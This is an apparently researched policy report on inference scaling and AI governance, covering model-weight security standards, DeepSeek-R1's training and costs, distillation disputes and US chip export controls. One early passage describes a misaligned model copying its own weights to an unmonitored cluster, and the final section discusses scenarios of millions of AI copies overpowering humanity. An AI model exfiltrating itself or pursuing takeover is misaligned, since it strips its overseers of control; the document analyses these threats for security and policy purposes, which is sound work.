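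Labs also have to protect more than weights. Banerjee argues that weights reveal a model's architecture but little else about how to build the next one. The methods used to build a model are harder to guard. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that an employee can give some of them away in a brief conversation. Inference scaling probably made these methods more valuable relative to weights, since o1's improvement over GPT-4o came largely from a new way of training a model to reason. A rival that learned the method could apply it to its own model.

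Banerjee also includes the possibility that a misaligned model, one pursuing goals its developer didn't intend, steals its own weights by copying itself to an unmonitored cluster. It would need chips to run on, so high inference costs would limit how much it could do.

### Smaller models are easier to copy

Kidd also gave a reason to worry more about theft. One defence against a state that gets into a data centre is to limit how fast data can leave. If copying the weights would take a year at the maximum rate, defenders have time to notice. But inference scaling lets a developer get the same performance from a smaller model, which takes less time to copy, so the limit has to be tighter.

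If a developer uses a tenth of the training compute and makes up the difference with inference at Ord's exchange rate, the model is about a third as large. A thief can copy the weights three times as fast but pays eight or nine times as much for each use. That is still worthwhile for someone who wants a few answers, because a task that would have cost $168 now costs around $1,500, which is trivial compared with the cost of training.

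Such a limit is central to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting models against the most capable states. Hardware would cap the flow of data out of the secure area that holds the weights, so that the limit would work even if an intruder evaded every other defence. The draft assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave, and calls for other controls where they aren't.

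The cap would have to be about 63 kilobytes a second for a 2-terabyte model to take a year to copy. At that rate, a model a third as large would take about four months.

Long reasoning increases the amount of text a model outputs. At roughly four bytes of text per token, a server that generates 10,000 tokens a second produces 40 kilobytes a second, so the cap would allow the full output of only one or two servers. Thiergart and colleagues suggest deleting the reasoning before an answer leaves the secure area. If the model reasons for 20,000 tokens before each 500-token answer, only one token in 41 has to leave, and the same cap can serve about 65 servers. Reasoning models are thus easier to protect in one respect, because each server produces fewer answers and less text has to leave.

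A public service would have more difficulty staying under the cap. Sending a million users ten 500-token answers each per day requires about 20 gigabytes of outgoing text, several times what the cap allows. The draft standard avoids this problem because it covers models used inside a lab on a network with no outside connections.

Cheap hacking could make theft itself more likely. If a model can break into a hardened company network for $168, attackers can try far more networks than they could with human experts alone. Before AISI's results, Banerjee considered it very unlikely that AI would help weak attackers enough to steal weights from a leading lab. However, AISI's test network is a poor stand-in for a lab with a security team monitoring for attacks.

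### How well do companies protect their weights?

RAND's 2024 report defined five security levels, each matched to a more capable class of attacker than the last. A company at level 1 (SL1) can keep out amateurs, and one at SL3 can stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders. SL5 is meant to withstand a top-priority operation by the world's most capable states.

In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading labs were well short of that in May 2025. They were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, perhaps with some SL4 measures at the most advanced companies, and a few labs were much further behind. This was an informal judgement by a co-lead of the task force that later drafted the SL5 standard. The *International AI Safety Report* also found that security varied across developers, some of which had made no public commitments about it.

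Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which it uses for models that could seriously help someone cause a catastrophe, is meant to stop most attackers. According to passages quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), these include criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic expected to need protection against state-level thieves later, especially for models that could dramatically speed up AI research. The review criticised the company for being vague about how much it would spend on containment.

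Anthropic narrowed the standard in May 2025 by excluding all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Before that, it had explicitly excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for states. It made a larger change in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now thinks some of its old commitments, including one of RAND's security levels, make sense only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind. The blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new policy recommends SL4 for the industry and that Anthropic's own security must now protect against insiders.

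Anthropic made some commitments conditional because of competition, and none of these standards or assessments cites the cost of running a model as a reason to guard it less. RAND had listed inference compute among the things a thief would need, but only to point out how cheap it was.

The SL5 draft calls for stronger protection, partly because Thiergart and colleagues expect the value of frontier models to come increasingly from research inside the lab. They plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion. Nobody would spend that much to avoid a $100 million training run, so the attacker must want something else, such as to lead in AI research or to stop a rival from leading. The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

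## What did DeepSeek-R1 show about the spread of reasoning models?

A capability can also spread without theft. A rival can work out the method for itself, or a developer can publish a model's weights for anyone to download. In January 2025 DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, did both with R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as o1.

### The predictions

A week after the o1 announcement, Ball had written in Hyperdimensional that he expected a Chinese company to produce a similar model "within a few months, and perhaps sooner." He reasoned that o1's advantage came from a training method that would become public in time, and that researchers in China and elsewhere were already working on it. Any policy that relied on keeping advanced models away from adversaries was therefore unlikely to work.

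Others worried more about open weights. They feared that anyone with enough compute could train the next strong open-weight model to reason as o1 did and use it to develop harmful technologies before society was ready.

In February 2025, Ord made a forecast in the opposite direction. If a model's ability came from long reasoning rather than pre-training, everyone who downloaded it would have to pay for that reasoning on every task, so open-weight models would be less attractive to users and less dangerous if misused. Ord knew about R1 when he wrote this, but the forecast applied to his scenario of inference at deployment, in which pre-training stalled.

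Ball got the timing right. DeepSeek released a preview in November 2024, according to Verdict, and *Reasoning Revealed* reported that it performed about as well as o1-preview on several mathematics and problem-solving tests. The full R1 followed on 20 January 2025, 130 days after the o1 announcement. DeepSeek (2025) released the model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it, and invited people to train other models on its outputs.

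### How DeepSeek trained a model to reason

DeepSeek started from V3, a model it had released a month earlier. V3 is a mixture of experts, which means its network is divided into many parts and only a few of them process each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens.

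The paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains how DeepSeek added reasoning to its base model. Without showing the model any examples of good reasoning, the company gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program could check, and had it attempt each one 16 times. An attempt earned one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format.

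To decide how strongly to encourage or discourage each attempt, DeepSeek compared it with the other attempts at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If four of the 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, not counting the reward for format. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training makes the text of the correct attempts more likely.

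If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. The method therefore needs a base model that can already solve some of the problems. DeepSeek's longer account in Nature, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), reports that early experiments on two small models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, produced no meaningful improvement on the AIME. The method began to work well on models with 32 billion parameters or more.

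Over 10,400 training steps, the model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% and its answers grew longer, although DeepSeek never explicitly taught it how to reason. As the model learned to go back over its work, it used words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" five to seven times as often.

This first version, R1-Zero, produced reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To produce R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model, trained it on a few thousand readable examples, repeated the reinforcement learning, and added training on writing and general questions.

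R1 used much more inference compute than an ordinary model. On a set of problems from 2024 mathematics contests, it solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. Taking a majority vote over 16 GPT-4o answers used more tokens than R1 did and hardly raised the score. Ord had suspected that o1 did better than repeated guessing. That looks right for R1, at least when there is no checker to pick out the correct guess.

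### How close was R1 to o1?

DeepSeek compared R1 with the version of o1 dated 17 December 2024, using scores that OpenAI had published.

| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 65.9% | 63.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 53.3% | 61.7% |
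| SimpleQA (recall of facts) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* counted 11 tests with scores for both R1 and o1, and o1 did better on six. Epoch AI suspected that o1 was still slightly better overall, because developers tend to publish results that make their own models look good. The 2025 AIME, which took place after R1's training, supports this view, with o1 solving 80% of the problems and R1 solving 75%.

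The largest gap is in recalling facts. Long reasoning can't recover a fact the model never learned, so a smaller pre-training run may weaken factual recall more than mathematical ability.

### What did R1 cost?

DeepSeek trained both models on Nvidia H800 chips, and it calculated the costs at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
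| Rest of V3's training | 124,000 | $0.25 million |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Generating data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

The total cost is about $5.9 million, including $294,000 for reasoning. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* compared this with the tens of millions of dollars that rival models were thought to have cost.

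These figures cover only the successful training runs. The V3 figure leaves out earlier research and experiments with designs and data. The R1 figure leaves out preparatory work on a 30-billion-parameter model with older A100 chips. Neither includes salaries. V3 trained on 2,048 chips, but DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of that generation according to press reports, and Dario Amodei estimated they were worth about $1 billion. Repeating the whole project would have cost a newcomer far more than $6 million, while starting from the published base model and method might have cost only a few hundred thousand dollars.

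The usual formula gives V3's training compute. Only the parameters that work on each token count:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. If V3 had used all 671 billion parameters for every token, the same training would have taken about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, or six times the European threshold.

V3 was thus below both thresholds before it had any reasoning training, and DeepSeek had already reported that it performed about as well as GPT-4o, which Epoch AI thinks took nearly 12 times the compute. So R1 is only partly an example of inference scaling undermining thresholds. It was below them mostly because its base model was more efficient, and reasoning then raised that model's performance to o1's level.

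The reasoning training was also smaller than outsiders first thought. Epoch AI estimated that the first round of reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, but it had to guess how many attempts the model made and warned that this was the biggest uncertainty in its estimate. It assumed 1,024 questions per step with 64 attempts at each. DeepSeek later disclosed that it used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, or 128 times fewer attempts per step. If the attempts averaged 10,000 tokens, the run took about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP by Epoch AI's own formula.

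All the work on R1 took 147,000 chip-hours, 5% of V3's total. If the chips had run as efficiently as in pre-training, that would be 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is an upper estimate. The true figure is probably between this and the lower estimate, since chips do less arithmetic per hour when they generate long answers.

The difference hardly changes R1's total, but it matters for proposals to limit post-training. R1's reasoning training may have been under the 10^23 limit in MIRI's proposed treaty, although V3 would still have exceeded the treaty's 10^24 limit on pre-training.

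### The small models

Along with R1, DeepSeek released six smaller models, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. It made them by fine-tuning open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on 800,000 samples it had prepared with R1. It did not use reinforcement learning on the smaller models.

The 32-billion-parameter model solved 72.6% of the 2024 AIME, ahead of o1-mini's 63.6%. DeepSeek also ran reinforcement learning directly on the same base model for more than 10,000 steps, but that version solved only 47%. Training the model to imitate a stronger reasoner worked much better than reinforcement learning alone and took much less compute.

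Epoch AI guesses that the samples averaged 8,000 tokens, or 6.4 billion in total. By a rough calculation, training a 32-billion-parameter model on them two or three times takes around 3 × 10^21 FLOP, a thousandth of the compute used to pre-train V3. On H100 chips at 40% of their rated speed, that is about 2,100 chip-hours, or a little over $4,000 at $2 an hour. Generating the samples at R1's public price would add about $14,000. No proposed threshold is low enough to cover a project of that size.

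Ball had guessed that people might be able to run something like o1-mini on their own computers within 6 to 12 months. The 32-billion-parameter model arrived in four months. At four bits per parameter, it takes up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a good home machine.

The distilled models had a narrower range of abilities than R1. The smallest scored 28.9% on the AIME, a mathematics exam, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, but only 33.8% on the GPQA Diamond science questions, where GPT-4o scored 49.9%. A policymaker who looked only at the mathematics scores would have overestimated what these small models could do.

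### A breakdown of controls, or a point on a curve?

Some people read R1 as evidence that the existing controls had failed. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that American limits on chip sales might even be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use compute more efficiently. Critics of training-compute thresholds had a simpler argument, which was that R1 rivalled o1 but had been trained with less compute than either threshold.

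Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, found this less surprising. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published the week after R1's release, he guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. He considered V3 about half as good, in terms of compute, as American models from a year before. On that trend, it should have cost about an eighth as much to train (a factor of four for the year and two for the lower quality). Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If the figure was $40 million, an eighth would be $5 million, close to what DeepSeek reported. Amodei concluded that V3 was an expected point on a falling cost curve, and that a Chinese company getting there first was new.

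He found R1 less impressive than V3. Companies had just begun to spend money on this kind of reinforcement learning, so raising the budget from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. Anyone with a strong base model could afford that. He called this a temporary "crossover point" and expected few companies to keep up once the leaders were spending hundreds of millions or billions on reasoning training.

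Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing for tighter chip controls, but his arithmetic is roughly right. The compute estimates for GPT-4o and V3 differ by a factor of 12, which is not far from his factor of eight.

Amodei's account still leaves a problem for anyone who relies on a fixed compute threshold. If compute needs fall fourfold a year, an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today will take 2.5 × 10^24 next year and less than 10^24 in about 20 months. A model that needs less compute than the threshold will fall outside it whether or not the efficiency gain was expected. The two readings do conflict over chips, because Amodei thought that keeping up at the next stage would take millions of them.

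### Did DeepSeek copy American models?

Soon after R1 came out, OpenAI began to complain privately that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In a February 2026 memo to a congressional committee, reported by the Taipei Times (2026), the company accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work and of using new methods to hide what it was doing.

Anthropic made more detailed accusations that month in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It said three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic said it had traced some of the accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers. Their prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might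 have led to a finished answer. They also had Claude grade answers to supply rewards for another model's reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges, but a small amount of this kind of data can improve a model substantially, as DeepSeek had shown with its own 800,000 samples. Anthropic did not say that any of the exchanges were used to train R1.

The American government did make that claim about American companies' models in general. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology policy chief, accused China and other foreign actors of distillation campaigns, as ASIS International reported. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI made a similar accusation in a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said that DeepSeek had been extracting reasoning and other abilities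 from American models since at least 2024 to train R1 and V3. They also named five other Chinese companies and called distillation the core of the companies' strategy.

China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American developers also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. Some independent researchers were sceptical of a similar claim about Moonshot's Kimi K3 because they saw a lack of evidence, and some credited the model's technical innovations, according to a July report, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). OpenAI still accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation at the end of September, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

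In the Nature version of the R1 paper, DeepSeek said it pre-trained V3 only on web pages and e-books and added no synthetic data. Some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from those models indirectly. To show that reasoning could develop without any exposure to o1, DeepSeek applied its reinforcement learning to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, before OpenAI released o1. The resulting model solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version.

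The experiment is good evidence that the method works by itself, but weaker evidence about R1, which scored far higher and went through several more stages. DeepSeek's statement about web pages and e-books covers only pre-training, so it doesn't contradict a claim that the company used outputs from American models later in training. The amounts would be consistent with that claim. The advisory's figure of billions of tokens, taken by all six companies together, is tiny compared with V3's 14.8 trillion pre-training tokens but about the size of the fine-tuning set that DeepSeek built for R1.

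How much DeepSeek copied affects what a government could do about the next R1. If Chinese developers depend heavily on the outputs of American models, American companies can slow them down by checking customers more carefully and hiding their models' reasoning. Those measures will achieve little if the developers depend mainly on a published method and a good base model. Anthropic's account of MiniMax suggests that access matters at least somewhat. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

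### Open-weight models in 2026

Open-weight models were still months behind the best closed ones in 2026, and the gap had changed little. In early 2025 Epoch AI put DeepSeek about six months behind the leading American labs, and Amodei put V3 at seven to ten months behind. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that the gap in hacking ability was four to seven months. These estimates measure different things, so they can't show that the gap shrank, but they give no sign that it grew much. The institute made its estimate before OpenAI's Astra models broke into its hardest test network, and the gap may have widened since.

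Amodei's crossover point lasted longer than he expected. Well over a year after R1, several Chinese companies were still producing strong reasoning models, although the leading companies were by then spending far more on reinforcement learning. Anthropic attributes much of the Chinese companies' progress to distillation.

Ord's forecast about cost has been less accurate for users who share hardware than for those who don't. R1 launched at $2.19 per million output tokens, while VentureBeat's *Open-source DeepSeek-R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1* gives o1's price as $60. At those prices, the 8,793 tokens R1 needed for a typical contest problem cost about 2 cents, compared with 53 cents for the same number from o1. Epoch AI attributed most of the difference to OpenAI's profit margin. Ord had compared an open reasoning model with an equally good open model that needed less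 inference, but most people were choosing between R1 and o1. For them, heavy inference made an open model more attractive because any company could host it and compete on price.

Someone who wants to run a model privately faces different costs. Suppose an eight-chip server rents for $24 an hour. If it handles many requests together and generates 10,000 tokens a second, a million tokens cost about 67 cents. If it answers one request at a time at 50 tokens a second, roughly the speed at which DeepSeek served each request, a million tokens cost $133, and the contest problem takes three minutes and costs $1.17. Heavy inference therefore pushes casual users towards shared services, where a provider can see them. It does little to deter someone who makes thousands of attempts at one problem, because those attempts alone can keep the server busy.

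By the time Scientific American wrote about the Nature paper, people had downloaded R1 from Hugging Face 10.9 million times, more than any other open-weight model on the site. Downloads are a poor measure of use, and no public record shows how long people let private copies reason. DeepSeek warned that open-weight models are easier to trick into giving harmful answers when people run them locally, because they lack the separate filters that protect its own service.

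By 2026, a lack of ability seems to have limited open-weight models more than running costs did. The open-weight models that the AI Security Institute tested were cheaper to run than Claude Opus but did not get all the way through the institute's simulated network.

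## Did chip export controls matter more or less once inference drove performance?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. The controls mainly targeted training, because a Chinese company without large clusters of good chips would struggle to train a frontier model. Inference scaling led some people to predict that the controls would matter more, and others to predict that they would matter less.

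In January 2025 Caputo warned that the controls would be "useless" if better algorithms or more data replaced compute as the main source of progress. In that case chips might even become plentiful, because the leading companies would stop buying so many for ever larger training runs. But in the same essay Caputo also considered a future in which inference chips become scarce and whoever has the most compute keeps an advantage.

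Heim told ChinaTalk that long reasoning ties up chips. A country short of chips might therefore match the best models but be unable to offer them to many people or let them reason for long. Kidd expected export rules to need adapting, because the best chips for inference may not be the best for training.

### Why a slow chip can be good at inference

The American rules measured chips mainly by arithmetic speed. A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is how many trillion operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. From October 2023 the main limit for sales to China was a TPP of 4,800, and Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below it.

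| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 96 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | 80 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | 141 |

In training, a chip processes many tokens at once and uses each weight many times after fetching it from memory. Training speed therefore depends mainly on how fast the chip does arithmetic, and an H100 does it nearly seven times as fast as an H20.

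When generating text, by contrast, the chip has to read the weights from memory again for every token. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 70 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. An H20 can read that much 57 times a second, so it can generate at most 57 tokens a second for a single user, using less than 3% of its arithmetic capacity. An H100 can generate at most 48 tokens a second.

A provider with many users can fetch the weights once and apply them to a whole batch of requests. Batching makes arithmetic speed matter again, and an H20 reaches its limit at about 37 simultaneous requests, compared with about 295 for an H100. But for every new token, the chip must also reread a stored record of that request's earlier text. Requests usually can't share these records, and long reasoning makes them large.

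In a model built like Meta's Llama 3 70B, a request of 20,000 tokens needs about 3.3 gigabytes for its key-value cache, stored in 8-bit numbers. After loading the model's weights, a server with eight H20s has room for about 210 such requests, and one with eight H100s has room for about 170. Either server takes about 24 milliseconds to read its full memory, which is longer than the arithmetic takes, so both generate the next token for all their requests in about the same time. The H20 server holds more requests and therefore generates about a fifth more text, although its chips are far below the American limit on arithmetic speed.

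The H20 does worse when a model has to read a long prompt, because the chip can process all of the prompt's tokens together and computing power then limits its speed. Agents that search large codebases do a lot of this reading. But reinforcement learning consists largely of generating attempts, so H20s can also help a company train its next reasoning model.

### From the diffusion rule to the H200

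The Biden administration issued its AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before DeepSeek released R1. The rule required licences for advanced chips worldwide and introduced a control on the weights of closed models (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). Close allies could buy chips freely, most other countries were limited to around 50,000 advanced chips unless buyers met security conditions, and China could buy almost none.

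The export control on model weights applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. That threshold, like others at the same level, would have excluded o1 and most of the Claude models of 2026. The control also did not cover open-weight models, so it would not have applied to an American equivalent of R1.

Companies were due to start complying with the rule in May 2025. That month the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, announced that it would not enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that industry and allied governments had protested against the rule. BIS formally repealed the rule and the control on model weights in November 2026.

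In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip with the same memory bandwidth or the same speed of connection to other chips. This partly matched the change Kidd expected, although officials' stated reason was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion. In July it said that the government had promised to grant the licences, and in August it agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

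After a summit with President Xi, Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the much stronger H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026. The bureau would no longer presume that it should refuse licences for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

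The legal test now included memory bandwidth, but the limit was generous. The H200 improves on the H20 much more for training than for inference. It has nearly seven times the arithmetic speed, but in the long-reasoning example above, an H200 server would generate only about a quarter more text than an H20 server.

The rule capped shipments of each chip model to China at half the number shipped to American customers. Buyers had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely, including for inference, and a laboratory in the United States had to test the chips first. Nvidia's H200 is made in Taiwan, so those bound for China had to enter the United States, where a 25% tariff applied.

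### Licences without deliveries

The United States approved far more chips than China seems to have received. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reported that officials approved about 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Companies had asked for 3.4 million, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). If all the approved chips had been H200s, they would have given China's whole industry about half the computing capacity OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

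In July, a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had arrived in China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Sales then picked up briefly, and Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November, the company said it had stopped shipping them and had no plans to resume. It gave no reason, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story.

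By then the Chinese government was restricting chip imports to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, while several big internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Dividing $2.4 billion by 600,000 gives $4,000 a chip, which is far too low for an H200, so either most of the chips must have come through other sales or the estimate is too high. If the estimate is right, the idle chips could give about 310 million people ten long-reasoned answers a day, assuming 240 eight-chip servers for every million users. Something other than American export controls kept those chips out of mainland data centres.

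Other chips reached China despite the export controls. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the research firm of that name, puts the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. If eight H200s draw 10 kilowatts, that could be as many as 1.2 million H200s.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company could also use chips without importing them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reminded exporters in May that they had needed a licence since November 2023 to sell chips to a Chinese company's foreign offices. But the company could still rent time in somebody else's data centre.

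The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, was meant to close this gap. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that will supply a "significant volume" of compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt. The bureau also considered the risk of diversion too high in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, so it began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to those countries, with an exception for American companies there.

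BIS said it wanted to keep Chinese companies from using this computing power for "training or running" advanced models. The rule is probably much better at preventing training. Its threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. That is a tiny cluster for training a frontier model, but at the rate used above it could serve nearly 400,000 people with answers that require long reasoning.

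According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold applies to each data centre, or to a group of data centres linked to work as one. A Chinese developer that rented 700 chips from each of ten unconnected companies would apparently stay below it everywhere. Splitting the chips this way would make training very inefficient but would hardly affect inference. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese labs may respond by training in China and running their models overseas.

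The threshold also counts only arithmetic, so a data centre could supply twice as many chips before reaching it if each had the same memory bandwidth but half the arithmetic speed. The export rules have therefore adapted to inference only in part, because memory bandwidth is included in the test for selling chips to China but not in the test for renting them out.

### Were Chinese developers short of inference compute?

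In July 2026 Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers for its Kimi K3 model. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) attributed the pause to surging demand and a shortage of compute. Moonshot said it was putting existing subscribers first, according to *Demand Outpaces Supply* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). The pause is strong evidence of a shortage, because the company was turning away people who wanted to pay.

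DeepSeek began rationing its free service on 15 November. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026) reported that some users reached a daily limit in less than two hours and that the maximum input fell to about 40,000 characters. DeepSeek told users that its servers were busy. This is weaker evidence of a compute shortage, because a company may limit free use for other reasons, but it fits a wider pattern. Caixin's *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026) found that Chinese labs with limited compute were seeking growth in applications and tools for agents while new models came more slowly.

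Other evidence, however, suggests that Chinese AI companies were not badly short of chips. Huxiu's *KIMI之殇* (2026) reports that China was processing about 500 trillion tokens a day by June 2026, nearly four times as many as in December. In October Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came close to Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of agents' command-line work, and charged developers about a third less per token for it than for K3. A company that short of chips would more likely have raised its prices.

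Some Moonshot subscribers on the 199-yuan monthly plan nearly used up their allowance after a few complex tasks. One developer estimated that the old 699-yuan plan had provided 1.94 times as much use as the new one, valued at the prices developers pay. If the estimate used each model's own prices, the price cut alone would account for a ratio of about 1.5, and the token allowance would have shrunk by only about a quarter.

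The shortage was therefore real, but it arose because supply, though growing quickly, couldn't keep up with demand. American companies, which faced no export controls, couldn't get enough compute in 2026 either. The controls probably worsened the shortage in China, where the domestic alternative was also limited. DeepSeek reportedly planned to deploy at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, but Huxiu describes bottlenecks in manufacturing, packaging and high-bandwidth memory. The United States had restricted sales of that memory to China in December 2024, and that restriction may limit Chinese inference more than a cap on chips' arithmetic speed. China's own import restrictions also worsened the shortage.

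Export controls still mattered for training, and chips did not become plentiful, although Caputo had thought they might. Radar Digital's *US restrictions delay Z.ai and Moonshot AI models* (2026) reported in late November that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, and that Kimi K4 and Z.ai's GLM-5.5 could slip to 2027. The causes were limited access to chips and American companies' new defences against distillation, so the chip rules alone don't explain the delays. The delays are also forecasts, made a week after the remote-access rule took effect.

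Up to then, the controls had not kept Chinese models far behind the frontier. Senators who wanted tighter rules cited estimates of a six-to-nine-month gap, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Strong models with rationed access are roughly what one would expect from Heim's argument. But a chip shortage at DeepSeek or Moonshot limits only the service those companies can provide directly. Once they publish a model's weights, a company outside China can run the model for its own customers on chips it buys freely.

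## Would the first highly capable systems cost too much to run widely?

A shortage of chips is also relevant to an older worry that a company could go from having no human-level AI to running millions of copies of one almost overnight. Training a frontier model takes so many chips that the developer can use them to run a huge number of copies once training ends. Inference scaling seemed to make this less likely, because each copy would need more compute to do the same work.

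### How many copies could the training chips run?

Holden Karnofsky gave a well-known estimate in 2022, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He imagined a system that could do anything a person can do remotely from a computer, and assumed that it would take 10^30 FLOP to train and 10^14 FLOP per second to run. The training compute would then be enough to run one copy for

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

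or about 300 million years. Equivalently, the developer could run 300 million copies for a year, a workforce about 6% the size of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and look for ways to use it more efficiently. Karnofsky argued that such a population could defeat humanity if it had that aim, even if no copy was cleverer than a person.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects a developer to be able to run "millions of instances" of a model on the resources used to train it, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He thinks the computing clusters projected for about 2027 will be large enough for this.

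The numbers are so high because training on a token takes three times as much compute as generating one, whatever the model's size. If a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days, the same chips could generate 45 trillion tokens in the next 90 days, or 5.8 million a second. At a very rough human pace of one token a second, that matches nearly 6 million people thinking around the clock. The true figure would be lower, because chips usually do less arithmetic per hour when they generate text.

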